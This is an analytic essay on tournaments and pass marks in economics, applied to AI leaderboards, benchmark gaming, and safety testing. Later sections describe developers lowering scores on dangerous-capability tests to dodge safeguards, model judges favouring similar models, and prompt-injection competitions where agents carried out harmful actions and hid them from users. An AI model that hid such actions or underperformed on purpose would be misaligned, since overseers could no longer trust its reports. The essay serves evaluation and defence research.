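The principle has limits. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the original proof assumes the employer only has to discourage small reductions in effort. A worker might be tempted to stop working entirely, and a signal that detects small reductions may not help prevent that. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may have no value if the employer cannot adjust pay in response, for example because a worker who appears to have been lazy was already going to get no bonus.

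Holmström advises against completely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. Executives don't control the price, but they can respond to this kind of luck by changing how much they invest, and that decision should depend on the price.

### When a tournament beats individual contracts

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compare the best possible tournament with the best possible individual contracts. Under an individual contract, a worker's pay can depend on their own output in any way the employer chooses, but on nothing else. In the model, the employer is indifferent to risk, and the workers are identical and dislike risk. Common luck adds the same amount to every worker's output.

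When no luck is common to all workers, individual contracts are always at least as good for the employer as tournaments, and strictly better than any tournament that gives people a reason to work. The proof starts from an arbitrary tournament. For each level of output, the employer works out how well off a worker with that output would have been on average under the tournament, then pays a fixed amount that makes the worker exactly that well off. The reward for effort stays the same, but the risk from rivals' luck is gone, so workers who dislike risk will accept less money.

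If common luck varies enough, the result reverses and the best tournament is at least as good as the best individual contracts. A person's output then shows so little about their effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage, which gives no incentive, whereas common luck has no effect on the tournament. A tournament is also better if the group is large enough, however much common luck varies. In a very large group, a person's rank shows almost exactly how well they did apart from the common luck, so the employer does about as well as if it could observe that luck. For small groups and moderate common luck, the theorems don't establish which is better.

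Some of Lazear and Rosen's examples look inconsistent with this, but a tournament may beat a piece rate without beating the best individual contract. A piece rate raises pay by the same amount for every unit of output, while the best individual contract can take any shape. In one example, luck is entirely individual, yet a fairly wealthy contestant prefers a tournament to a piece rate until the variance of luck reaches about 3. A poorer contestant switches at about 0.2.

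Green and Stokey also show that the best tournament doesn't depend on how common luck is distributed. The employer can design it without knowing k, and disagreements about the state of the economy don't change how hard the workers work. Effort under a threshold is much more sensitive to common luck. Suppose s is 1 and both representatives learn, before deciding how hard to work, that the economy will lower sales by two units. At their usual effort, a little more work raises the chance of passing at a rate of only 0.05 instead of 0.40, so they may well give up. A boom of two units has the same effect, because they expect to pass anyway. In the tournament, the rate is 0.28 in all three cases.

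An experiment by Wu and Roe (2003) comparing the two kinds of contract partly supported these predictions. Participants were generally better off with fixed standards unless common shocks were large, and those in the employer's role also tended to do better with fixed standards when the shocks were small or moderate. But effort in tournaments appeared to fall as common shocks became more variable, when in the basic model it should have stayed the same, possibly because participants didn't see that a shock to everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. If so, tournaments protect people less in practice than the theory suggests.

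### Good years, winning margins and penalties

Common luck can also change how much effort achieves. On a farm, an hour of work may produce more in a year with good weather. Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, therefore let the shared conditions multiply effort:

**output = conditions × effort + own luck**

In a tournament between two farmers, effort adjusts automatically to the weather. If good weather doubles the output of each hour, an extra hour also raises a farmer's output relative to the rival's by twice as much. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, both farmers work twice as hard for the same prize. Under a fixed quota, a bad year can make the quota so hard to meet that neither farmer tries. Nalebuff and Stiglitz regard the tournament's flexibility as a main attraction of competition.

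They also show that the employer can usually improve a simple tournament by requiring a minimum winning margin and treating anything closer as a tie. In the sales example with s at 1, a margin of half a unit turns 28% of contests into ties, in which both people receive a middle payment. Each person's chances of the top and bottom payments both fall from 50% to 36%. The incentive falls by only 6%, from 0.28 to 0.265, so the employer gets a little less effort but exposes people to much less risk.

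In large groups, penalising the lowest result motivates people better than rewarding the highest. Each of 100 equal contestants has only a 1% chance of the top prize, so someone who stops working gives up very little. If there is a penalty for coming last, someone who stops working is likely to incur it.

A tournament also needs some luck to work. If the prize gap is 4, the loser gets nothing and the cost of effort is the same as before, each person can expect to receive 2. Under the condition for equal effort, they work harder as luck shrinks, and once s falls below about 0.56, the cost of that effort exceeds 2. Each person would then do better by making no effort, so stable equal effort is impossible. Nalebuff and Stiglitz analyze the case with no individual luck, in which contestants have to vary their effort unpredictably. In their example, each person's net benefit is 0.50 under the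 ideal arrangement, 0.44 in a contest between two people, and only 0.03 in a contest among ten, because the competition uses up nearly all the gains.

### Motivating people and selecting them

In Lazear and Rosen's basic tournament, the two representatives are equally able and work equally hard, so luck alone decides who wins. The employer gets the effort it paid for but doesn't learn which of them would make the better manager. A penalty for the lowest result among 100 people is even worse for finding the best one, however well it motivates them.

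A contest can only select among people who differ, and those differences can also affect who enters. In Lazear and Rosen's model, people know their own ability but employers don't, and weaker workers want to join the contests meant for stronger ones because the pay is better. This mixing generally leads one group to work too much and the other too little, so employers have to use credentials and past results to decide who may enter. *Economic Contests* studies contests that have to both sort and motivate people. It uses "climbing" for weaker people entering a contest meant for stronger ones and "slumming" for the reverse, and concludes that organisers can manage both through the size of the prizes and how precisely they monitor results.

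### Unequal contestants

Suppose one contestant would produce two units more than the other if both worked equally hard. Extra effort changes the result only if luck almost exactly cancels that lead, which is much less likely than the two having nearly equal luck. The table shows how quickly incentives fall as the lead grows, with s at 1 and no common luck. The last column shows the incentive under a fixed threshold for someone whose expected output is the same distance above or below it.

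| Lead or distance | Chance that the stronger person wins | Rate in the tournament | Rate under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.03 | 0.004 |

When one person in a tournament is stronger than the other, both lose the same amount of incentive, because extra effort by either is unlikely to change who wins. Under a threshold, people close to it have the strongest reason to work, while those far above or below it have hardly any.

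A handicap, as in amateur golf, can restore the incentive. If the employer adds two units to the weaker person's result, the contest is even again and the rate returns to 0.28. But the stronger person now wins only 50% of the time instead of 92%, so the employer can no longer tell from the result who is better. Lazear and Rosen find that if contestants can choose whom to compete against, the handicap settles at about half the difference in output. The stronger person would then win 76% of the time, and the employer would need a wider prize gap to get the same effort as from equally matched contestants.

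The best-known test of discouragement comes from professional golf. Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011) compared the scores of other leading players in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who was then far ahead of most of them. With Woods in the field, highly skilled players took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. But Woods chose his tournaments, so an analysis has to rule out that he played on harder courses, a common shock that would raise everyone's scores. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support the effect. The golf results therefore only weakly support the prediction, though it follows quite directly from the model.

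### Taking risks to win

Contestants can often choose how risky their methods are as well as how hard they work. If ten contestants have the same average result and a standard deviation of 1, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them switches to a method that is no better on average but has a standard deviation of 2, that person's chance rises to 24%. A very bad result leaves them no worse off than a narrow loss, since every place below first earns the same prize.

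A riskier method can seriously distort selection. A contestant who is one unit worse than the other nine would normally win less than 2% of the time. With the riskier method, the same contestant wins about 12% of the time, so an employer who takes the winner's result at face value would pick the worst candidate more often than any of the nine better ones.

Risk also weakens the incentive to work. If two contestants both double the spread of their luck, each still wins half the time, but the increase in the chance of winning from each extra unit of effort falls from 0.28 to 0.14, so both can work less. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), Hans Hvide showed that contestants who can choose both effort and risk may take a lot of risk and make little effort. He proposed giving the prize to whoever comes closest to a set level of output, so that extreme results no longer help. In 2003,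 Hvide and Eirik Kristiansen found that a contest may select better people if it has fewer contestants, because they gain less from taking risks in a smaller field.

Thresholds also tempt people to choose riskier methods, but only if they expect to fail. For someone whose expected output is one unit below the threshold, doubling the standard deviation of output from 1 to 2 raises the chance of passing from 16% to 31%. For someone one unit above it, the same change lowers the chance from 84% to 69%, so that person prefers the safer method. Whether the employer should mind the risk-taking depends on the work. Nalebuff and Stiglitz see it as an advantage in research, where a patent can encourage people to try risky methods that are more valuable on average but that they would otherwise avoid.

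### Sabotage and collusion

A tournament rewards a lead, and a contestant can increase a lead by producing more or by making a rival produce less. In the two-person model, one more unit from A and one less from B help A equally. With a prize gap of 4 and s at 1, either change raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 76% and A's expected prize by 1.04. If reducing B's output by a unit takes A less effort than producing an extra one, A does better by sabotaging B. A wider prize gap strengthens both motives. Under a fixed threshold, A gains nothing from B's failure.

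Open sabotage may be rare, but refusing to help has much the same effect. Holmström, citing a 1989 paper by Lazear, warns that comparing people who work together harms cooperation or leads to collusion. One remedy is to make the gap between prizes smaller, though this also reduces effort. Delaying a rival's work helps someone with nine rivals much less than someone with only one, unless the delayed rival is the clear favourite.

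The opposite problem is collusion, where contestants agree not to work. Two equal contestants each win half the time whether they both work hard or both do nothing, so both gain if neither works. With the numbers from the sales example and nothing for the loser, each has a net expected gain of 1.36 if they compete and 2.00 if they both stop working. The agreement is fragile because a contestant who secretly breaks it, choosing the best effort against an idle rival, has a net expected gain of 2.55. It is more likely to survive if the two can observe each other and expect to meet again. Lazear and Rosen avoid the problem by assuming that contestants don't communicate. A threshold fixed in advance gives contestants no reason to collude, since neither can pass by persuading the other to produce less.

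### Formats for finding the best contestant

Even without gambling, sabotage or collusion, a tournament can pick the wrong person, and its format affects how often that happens. In *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (2008), Dmitry Ryvkin and Andreas Ortmann compared how likely the best player is to win a single contest among everyone, a knockout, and a round robin, in which everyone plays everyone else.

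The number of games alone is a poor guide to how often a tournament selects the best player. Suppose the best of four players beats each of the others 70% of the time, and the other three are equally good. A knockout takes three games, and the best player has to win two of them, which happens 49% of the time. A round robin takes six games but also selects the best player 49% of the time if ties for first place are broken by lot. Half of its games are between the three weaker players, and the best player can win two of three games and still lose the title by lot.

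The organiser would do better to keep the knockout and make the final best of three. With single-game semifinals, the best player then wins 55% of the time, and the event takes at most five games. But a round robin shows more about the full order of the players, which matters to someone with several places to fill.

Knockout tournaments make it harder to keep contestants motivated in the final. A win in an early round brings the current prize and a chance at all the later ones, but finalists have no further round to reach. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, argues that organisers should therefore concentrate the prize money on the top ranks. The extra money for the winner replaces the incentive that future rounds provided earlier on.

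## How developers respond to rankings and thresholds

AI developers usually know which tests their customers look at. A developer can raise its model's score by making the model better at the work or by training it for the test. An employer who runs a sales tournament wants the extra effort it encourages, because that effort produces extra sales. But someone choosing a model gains little from test-specific training, which can raise the score without improving the model's work.

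### A leaderboard as a game

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a leaderboard as a game between its designer and the model developers. The designer first sets how the test will run. The developers see this and then simultaneously decide how much to train for the test. Unlike the designer, they know the true quality of every model. A model's score rises with its quality and with test-specific training. Each developer pays for this training and receives a reward that depends only on its rank. The designer wants the final ranking to match the order of true quality.

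Suppose that developers J, K, L and M have models with true qualities of 92, 89, 86 and 83. Adding x points to a model's score through test-specific training uses x² units of resources, and only first place brings a reward, worth 25 units. K can overtake J by adding slightly more than three points, which uses about 9 units. J can then retake first place by adding a fraction of a point, which uses almost nothing. K has used about 9 units for no reward and would do better not to train. But if K doesn't train, J doesn't need the extra fraction, and once J drops it, K has a reason to train again.

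In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium exists, the models rank in order of true quality. They also prove that no developer does test-specific training in equilibrium, provided ties go to the better model. The developer in last place gains nothing from such training if it stays last, so it does none. The developer above it can then keep its place without such training, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to first place.

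Such an outcome exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher rank adds to the reward. The paper's abstract claims that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, but according to the theorem this depends on the size of the rewards, which the paper assumes and doesn't measure. If the rewards for the four ranks in the example were 25, 20, 15 and 10, K would gain only 5 by overtaking J and wouldn't change its model. The operator of a public leaderboard can't control what a rank is worth, but a purchasing agency can, for instance by splitting a contract between the two best models.

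A leaderboard designer can instead make it harder to overtake a rival. Chen and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, the method that Zhang and colleagues used to make rankings agree across benchmarks. Further training then adds less, because the shared training has already produced the easy gains. If each extra point took ten times as much effort, K would need about 90 units of effort for a reward worth 25.

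The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, using model size as a stand-in for quality. Without shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, the estimated number was 384,668. That estimate extends fitted curves to more than 100 times the length of the training they describe, so it supports a large increase in the extra training needed but not a particular number. The theory also leaves out noise in the scores and assumes that developers know how good their rivals are.

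### The same developers facing a pass mark

Suppose instead that the agency admits every model that scores at least 90, and that passing is worth 25 to each developer. Developers no longer have to watch each other. K adds one point at a cost of 1, and L adds four at a cost of 16. M would need seven points, which would cost 49, so it doesn't try.

| Model | True quality | Score when the pass mark is 90 | Score when the pass mark is 95 |
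|---|---|---|---|
| J | 92 | 92 (passes) | 95 (passes) |
| K | 89 | 90 (passes) | 89 (fails) |
| L | 86 | 90 (passes) | 86 (fails) |
| M | 83 | 83 (fails) | 83 (fails) |

The outcome is stable, but two of the three admitted models are below the agency's standard, and those two have identical scores despite a three-point difference in quality. Raising the pass mark to 95 corrects the selection, because a reward of 25 covers at most five points of training. However, J's developer must then spend 9 on training that doesn't improve the model. The higher mark also fails if the developers have different amounts at stake. If passing were worth 100 to L's developer, it would spend 81 to gain nine points and pass, while the better model K would still fail.

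A pass mark also gives developers no reason to improve a model that already passes comfortably. If the pass mark is 90%, a developer whose model scores 97% could replace it with a smaller, cheaper version that scores 93%. That is a sensible saving if 90% is good enough for the work. But if the agency chose 90% only because no model could do better at the time, it may keep getting models that score around 90% long after better ones become possible.

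Because test scores are noisy, developers aim somewhat above the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% passes a 200-record test only about half the time. For a 95% chance of passing, its developer has to aim for a true accuracy of about 93%. With 2,000 records, about 91% is enough, so a more precise test reduces the margin developers need.

A reward for reaching the top ten has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues note that if the first k places all earn the same reward, the incentive concentrates around place k. But this boundary rises when competitors improve, so a developer just inside it can't safely stop improving its model.

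### Submitting the same model more than once

Developers can also improve their rank without further training. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into Bradley–Terry scores. The number of votes is limited, so two identical copies of a model will usually get slightly different scores. A developer that submits both can advertise the higher score.

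*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy of a model to an extra lottery ticket. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one of them submits five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%. A copy also changes the competition for every other model, which can help or hurt its developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and enough votes per pair, the added chance of winning outweighs any such harm for any model that has a real chance of winning a leaderboard its developer cares about.

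To see how much copying could help in practice, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and conversations with several turns, one extra copy moved some models up by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, probably because fewer models have scores close to theirs.

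### Having developers rank their own models

The remedy that Hays and colleagues propose requires each developer to rank its own models. The site estimates scores from the votes as usual, then lowers a model's score to that of any model its developer placed above it, if that score is lower:

**corrected score = lowest estimated score among the model itself and all models its developer ranked above it**

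Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If the votes give copy 1 a score of 1,480 and copy 2 a score of 1,500, the site lowers copy 2 to 1,480. If the scores are reversed, both stay as they are. In both cases, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 received. Even if the site doesn't know which models are copies, the second copy no longer gives the developer a second chance, because the developer had to rank them before seeing the votes.

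The guarantee is approximate, because a copy still changes the competition. Hays and colleagues measure a developer's gain on a scale where 1 means winning every leaderboard it cares about. Their introduction says that the gain from submitting anything other than one copy of each model is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. The detailed result also depends on m, the number of models. It limits the effect of one added model on the chance of winning to:

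**C/√m + Cₘ/√s**

The first constant, C, is the same for any number of models, while Cₘ may depend on m. For a fixed set of models, quadrupling the votes halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The paper gives no values for the constants, so Arena can't use the formula to calculate how many places a developer could gain. In the simulations, copies brought almost no benefit on average under the new rule, although a few models still rose by about two places.

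The proof assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that every pair of models receives the same number of votes, that differences in strength stay within a fixed range, and that all models enter at the same time. The last assumption matters most in practice because new models join Arena continually. A developer could submit one copy, look at its score, and then add another copy ranked above it, repeating this until one received a high score by chance.

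Developers may also rank their own models wrongly. Accurate self-rankings can't increase the largest error in the scores, but a false one can lower a good model's score no matter how many votes it has. Hays and colleagues suggest using a developer's ranking to correct the scores of two models only when their uncertainty intervals overlap, so that clear evidence from voters overrides the developer.

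Repeated attempts also make a pass mark less reliable. A model whose true score is one standard error below the mark has a 16% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 58% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The selector can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to say in advance which attempt will count.

### Manipulating a ranking through other models

A developer's model can even rise in the rankings when someone adds copies of another developer's model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that Bradley–Terry rankings behave like rankings by average win rate. Suppose model X beats Y in 45% of their matches and Z in 70%, while Y beats X in 55% and Z in 65%. Y ranks first, with an average of 60% against X's 57.5%. If someone adds two more copies of Z, X's average rises to 63.75% and Y's only to 62.5%, so X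 takes first place. This reversal is possible only because real results don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated manipulation of the ranking using more than 100,000 past Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding ten copies of whichever model helped the target model most usually raised the target by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to 4th. Dishonest voting had a larger effect, raising some models by as many as 20 places with up to 10,000 added votes, many of them on matches that didn't involve the target. The simulations show how sensitive the ranking is, but not how often anyone manipulates it or how many false votes a site would catch.

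A fixed test with its own pass mark avoids this problem, but a minimum Arena rating doesn't, because ratings are relative.

### Private tests before release

The best-known criticism of Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues. The paper analysed data from 2 million Arena matches and found that some companies, notably Meta, Google and OpenAI, could test dozens of model variants privately and publish only the best one. The researchers also submitted identical copies of a model and saw one rank several places above another. Hays and colleagues point out that the two copies' uncertainty intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the noise that Arena reported, although the site still gave them separate ranks.

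Arena published a response to the paper, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated. How much private testing distorts the ranking depends partly on which votes count towards the public score. Suppose a company tests ten variants, and that the variants' true strengths and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 rating points. The top-scoring variant will appear about 22 points better than the average variant, but only about 11 of those points are real. If the private votes count towards the public score, the model's score will start about 11 points too high. If Arena instead uses only votes collected after release, only the real advantage will remain.

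Hays and colleagues therefore consider private testing harmless in this respect as long as the public ranking uses only fresh votes, and they even recommend it as a way for developers to learn how to rank their own models. But fresh votes don't make access equal. A company that can test 30 variants learns more about what Arena's voters like than one that can test two, and some of those preferences may have little to do with accuracy. New votes for the winning variant also wouldn't fix two other problems that the paper raised, according to Fleisig and colleagues: Arena showed some models to voters more often than others and removed some without announcing it.

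### A crowded top

Noise and small tricks matter more when the leading models are close together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured how far other models trailed Arena's leader in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the average gap to the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, to the 20th by 61% and to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew to 2.4 times what it had been, so the crowding doesn't come only from companies that release many similar models.

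If the 10th model was once 60 points behind the leader, and the standard error of that gap was 20 points, noise would have put the 10th model ahead in about 0.14% of rankings. After the gap shrinks by 53%, to about 28 points, the same noise would put it ahead in about 8% of rankings. The site would need about 4.5 times as many votes to make this error as rare as before. For the 50th model, it would need almost nine times as many.

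When the top models are nearly equal, a customer loses little by choosing the wrong one. But a developer's reward may still depend on coming first, so close competition makes test-specific training and duplicate submissions more attractive, even though first place is then a weaker sign of quality.

Models are still better at different things. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's general level, Raman and colleagues found that in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall level suggests. These differences first grew and later shrank, so the evidence for lasting specialisation is partial. A hospital that needs one particular skill may still find a clear best model among leaders with almost equal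 overall scores.

Raman and colleagues say that their data don't establish whether competition on the leaderboard caused the crowding. The study has no comparable group of developers without a leaderboard. Developers did improve most where they were behind. When a developer trailed the leader by ten more points in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. But developers would probably work on their weaknesses anyway, since customers notice them too. The crowding could also have arisen because developers read the same research, hire from one another and may all be finding further progress harder.

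A longer list of models also narrows the gaps, even if developers don't change their behavior. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between the first and 50th models is about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 models and 1.9 among 300. That would be a reduction of about a quarter, well short of 66%, but the longer list may explain part of the crowding.

### Training on the test itself

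Some developers may train on the test questions themselves, not just practise similar tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to put its model first. They used a method from social choice theory, the study of voting rules, and treated each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate, so that training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up.

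The analysis used results from 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and from 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need under four ways of combining the results.

| Rule for the overall ranking | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
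| Highest median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| At least level with each rival on half the datasets | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Highest average win rate against the other models | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Average scores are easy to manipulate because a few large gains can make up for many small deficits. Suppose a model averages 60% on the 57 subjects and the leader averages 70%. The model trails by 570 points in total. If it scores 40% on ten subjects and training on them raises each score to 100%, it gains 600 points and takes first place. An average win rate limits this strategy, because beating every rival in a subject by one point counts as much as beating them by 50.

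Strong models need less extra training to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on at most five subjects when the ranking used average scores, compared with 5% when it used average win rates. These percentages are rough because they describe only 22 models.

One disadvantage of the win rate is that it depends on which other models are present. Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, switched from win rates to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason. Although ranking by win rate makes it harder to train on the test, it can make it easier to gain by adding copies of other models.

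A pass mark for the average score has the same weakness as a ranking by average score. The model in the example could rise from 60% to a pass mark of 70% by training on the same ten subjects. A selector could instead require a minimum score in every subject. A model failing 30 subjects would then have to improve in all 30.

The calculation assumes that a model scores 100% on any dataset it has trained on and gets no worse at anything else. An experiment suggests that this overstates how much a developer gains by training on test sets. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built open French and English language models and deliberately continued training some of them on a mixture that included benchmark test sets. This raised the models' scores from modest to competitive but moderately reduced the quality of the text they wrote. Even when test questions made up 75% of the mixture,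 the models beat comparable open models only by a reasonable margin.

Test questions can also enter the training data by accident. Godey and colleagues found that software for selecting high-quality web pages tends to score leaked benchmark questions very highly. A developer that filters its data carefully may therefore increase the share of test questions in it.

A leak of test questions that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can let a model pass a threshold it would otherwise have missed. A leak that helps only one candidate can distort both results. New questions that no developer has seen protect both methods against leaks, but not against practice on similar tasks.

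### Scoring low on purpose

Some thresholds give developers a reason to want their models to score low. A regulator might require extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. A developer whose model would score 65% can avoid the cost of those safeguards if the reported result is 59%.

A developer that wants a low score may be able to get one without training the model to fail, by leaving out helpful preparation, using a weak harness, or allowing fewer attempts. Such choices can move a score across a threshold even when nobody wants a low result. Practice did this in Wang and Heckel's hospital cases, and the harness did it for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

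High scores are more reliable evidence of a model's ability than low scores. A model that breaks into 65% of test networks it hasn't seen before can clearly do at least that well under those conditions. If it breaks into only 40%, it may be unable to do better, or nobody may have tried hard enough to get a higher score. A regulator can reduce this doubt by having an independent tester prepare the model and choose the harness.

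The rule for repeated tests also has to be reversed. If a model's true score is one standard error above the threshold, a single test will score it above the threshold 84% of the time. If its developer can run five independent tests and report the lowest score, the reported score will be above the threshold only 42% of the time, because all five scores have to be above it. The regulator should therefore see every result and not let the developer choose among them afterwards.

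Developers' strategic responses to a threshold may be visible in the scores. If developers train just enough to pass, scores should cluster slightly above the pass mark. If they try to avoid duties that apply above a threshold, scores should cluster slightly below it. A regulator could look for such clusters in hundreds of results, but with only ten models it could easily mistake chance for strategy.

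A developer also has less reason to hide a skill that customers want. If a company sells a model for its programming ability, and the same published score determines whether a safety duty applies, reporting a low score could reduce its sales. That pressure is much weaker for skills that few customers pay for, such as designing a pathogen, so tests of those skills depend more on independent testers.

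## Safety failings that all candidates share

An independent tester can stop a developer from choosing a convenient score, but if the tester only ranks the candidates, the ranking will still miss any failing they all share. For many purposes this does little harm, because the best available model is usually worth having. But when the failing concerns safety, using none of the models may be better than using the least dangerous one.

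### An accurate ranking with an unacceptable winner

Suppose a company wants a chatbot for its website and tests five models with 1,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help with a fraud. A model fails a request if it helps, and the company will accept a failure rate of up to 5%. The models fail 30%, 32%, 35%, 38% and 40% of the requests. Even if these figures are exactly right, the top-ranked model fails six times as often as the company can accept.

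In the simple model, shared quality g accounts for the average failure rate of 35%, and individual quality d moves each model at most five points above or below that average. A ranking reflects only these individual differences. If the chatbot gets 100 harmful requests a day, choosing the best model over the worst prevents ten harmful answers a day. The best model still gives 30 harmful answers a day, while the company's standard allows five.

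A common shock could produce the same results. Perhaps 280 of the 1,000 requests only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and all five models rightly answer them but are marked as failing. The winner then has 20 real failures in 720 harmful requests, or 2.8%, and meets the standard. The runner-up has 40, or 5.6%, and narrowly misses it. As with the hospital's letters, reading a few dozen of the failed answers would show which explanation is right.

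If the company has to decide before anyone has read them, it can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. With p as the probability that the models really share the failing, rejecting all of them is better when:

**p × harm from using an unsafe model > (1 − p) × benefit lost by rejecting a safe one**

If the probability p that all the candidates share a failing is 20%, the company should reject them all when the harm would be more than four times the benefit. Even a fairly unlikely shared failing can therefore be a good reason to keep the threshold.

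### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different developers may still share failings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The average pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

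Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A selector can therefore rely less on variety among the candidates when they are more capable.

Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong options tempt almost any reader, so random choice is a low baseline for comparison. Two good models will also agree on a right answer that the answer key wrongly marks as incorrect. Errors in the key affect all the models at once, and they probably account for a larger share of the mistakes recorded for the most accurate models than for weaker ones.

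Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. A simple version of the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

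If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The published version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. On this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Both studies rely mainly on exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

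Model judges also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

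A safety threshold can reveal a failing that all the candidates share only if the people or software marking them don't share it too. If the markers overlook the same danger as the candidates, every model may pass.

Using several models to check one another helps less for the same reason. If three models each failed on 30% of harmful requests independently, all three would fail on only 2.7% of them. If they failed on the same requests, all three would fail on 30%. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable case in hiring, where up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of this agreement is error.

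### Competitions in which every model failed

More direct evidence on safety comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition run by the company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, for example by revealing private data. The competition's 44 scenarios simulated ordinary uses such as shopping and healthcare.

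More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours after a single attempt at each, and most did so for nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts.

A rule that required agents to withstand all the attacks would have rejected every agent. A ranking would still have selected a Claude model, because Claude models resisted the attacks better than the others. Attacks that worked on a robust model usually worked on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to fail in similar ways.

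The models in a later competition did better, but all of them still failed sometimes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people against 13 models. The participants hid instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

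That is a 17-fold difference, but how much it matters depends on how persistent the attacker is. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 8 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. Someone working by hand may give up before making 139 attempts, but someone who automates them probably won't.

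The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants could choose which of the anonymous models to attack. Still, most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

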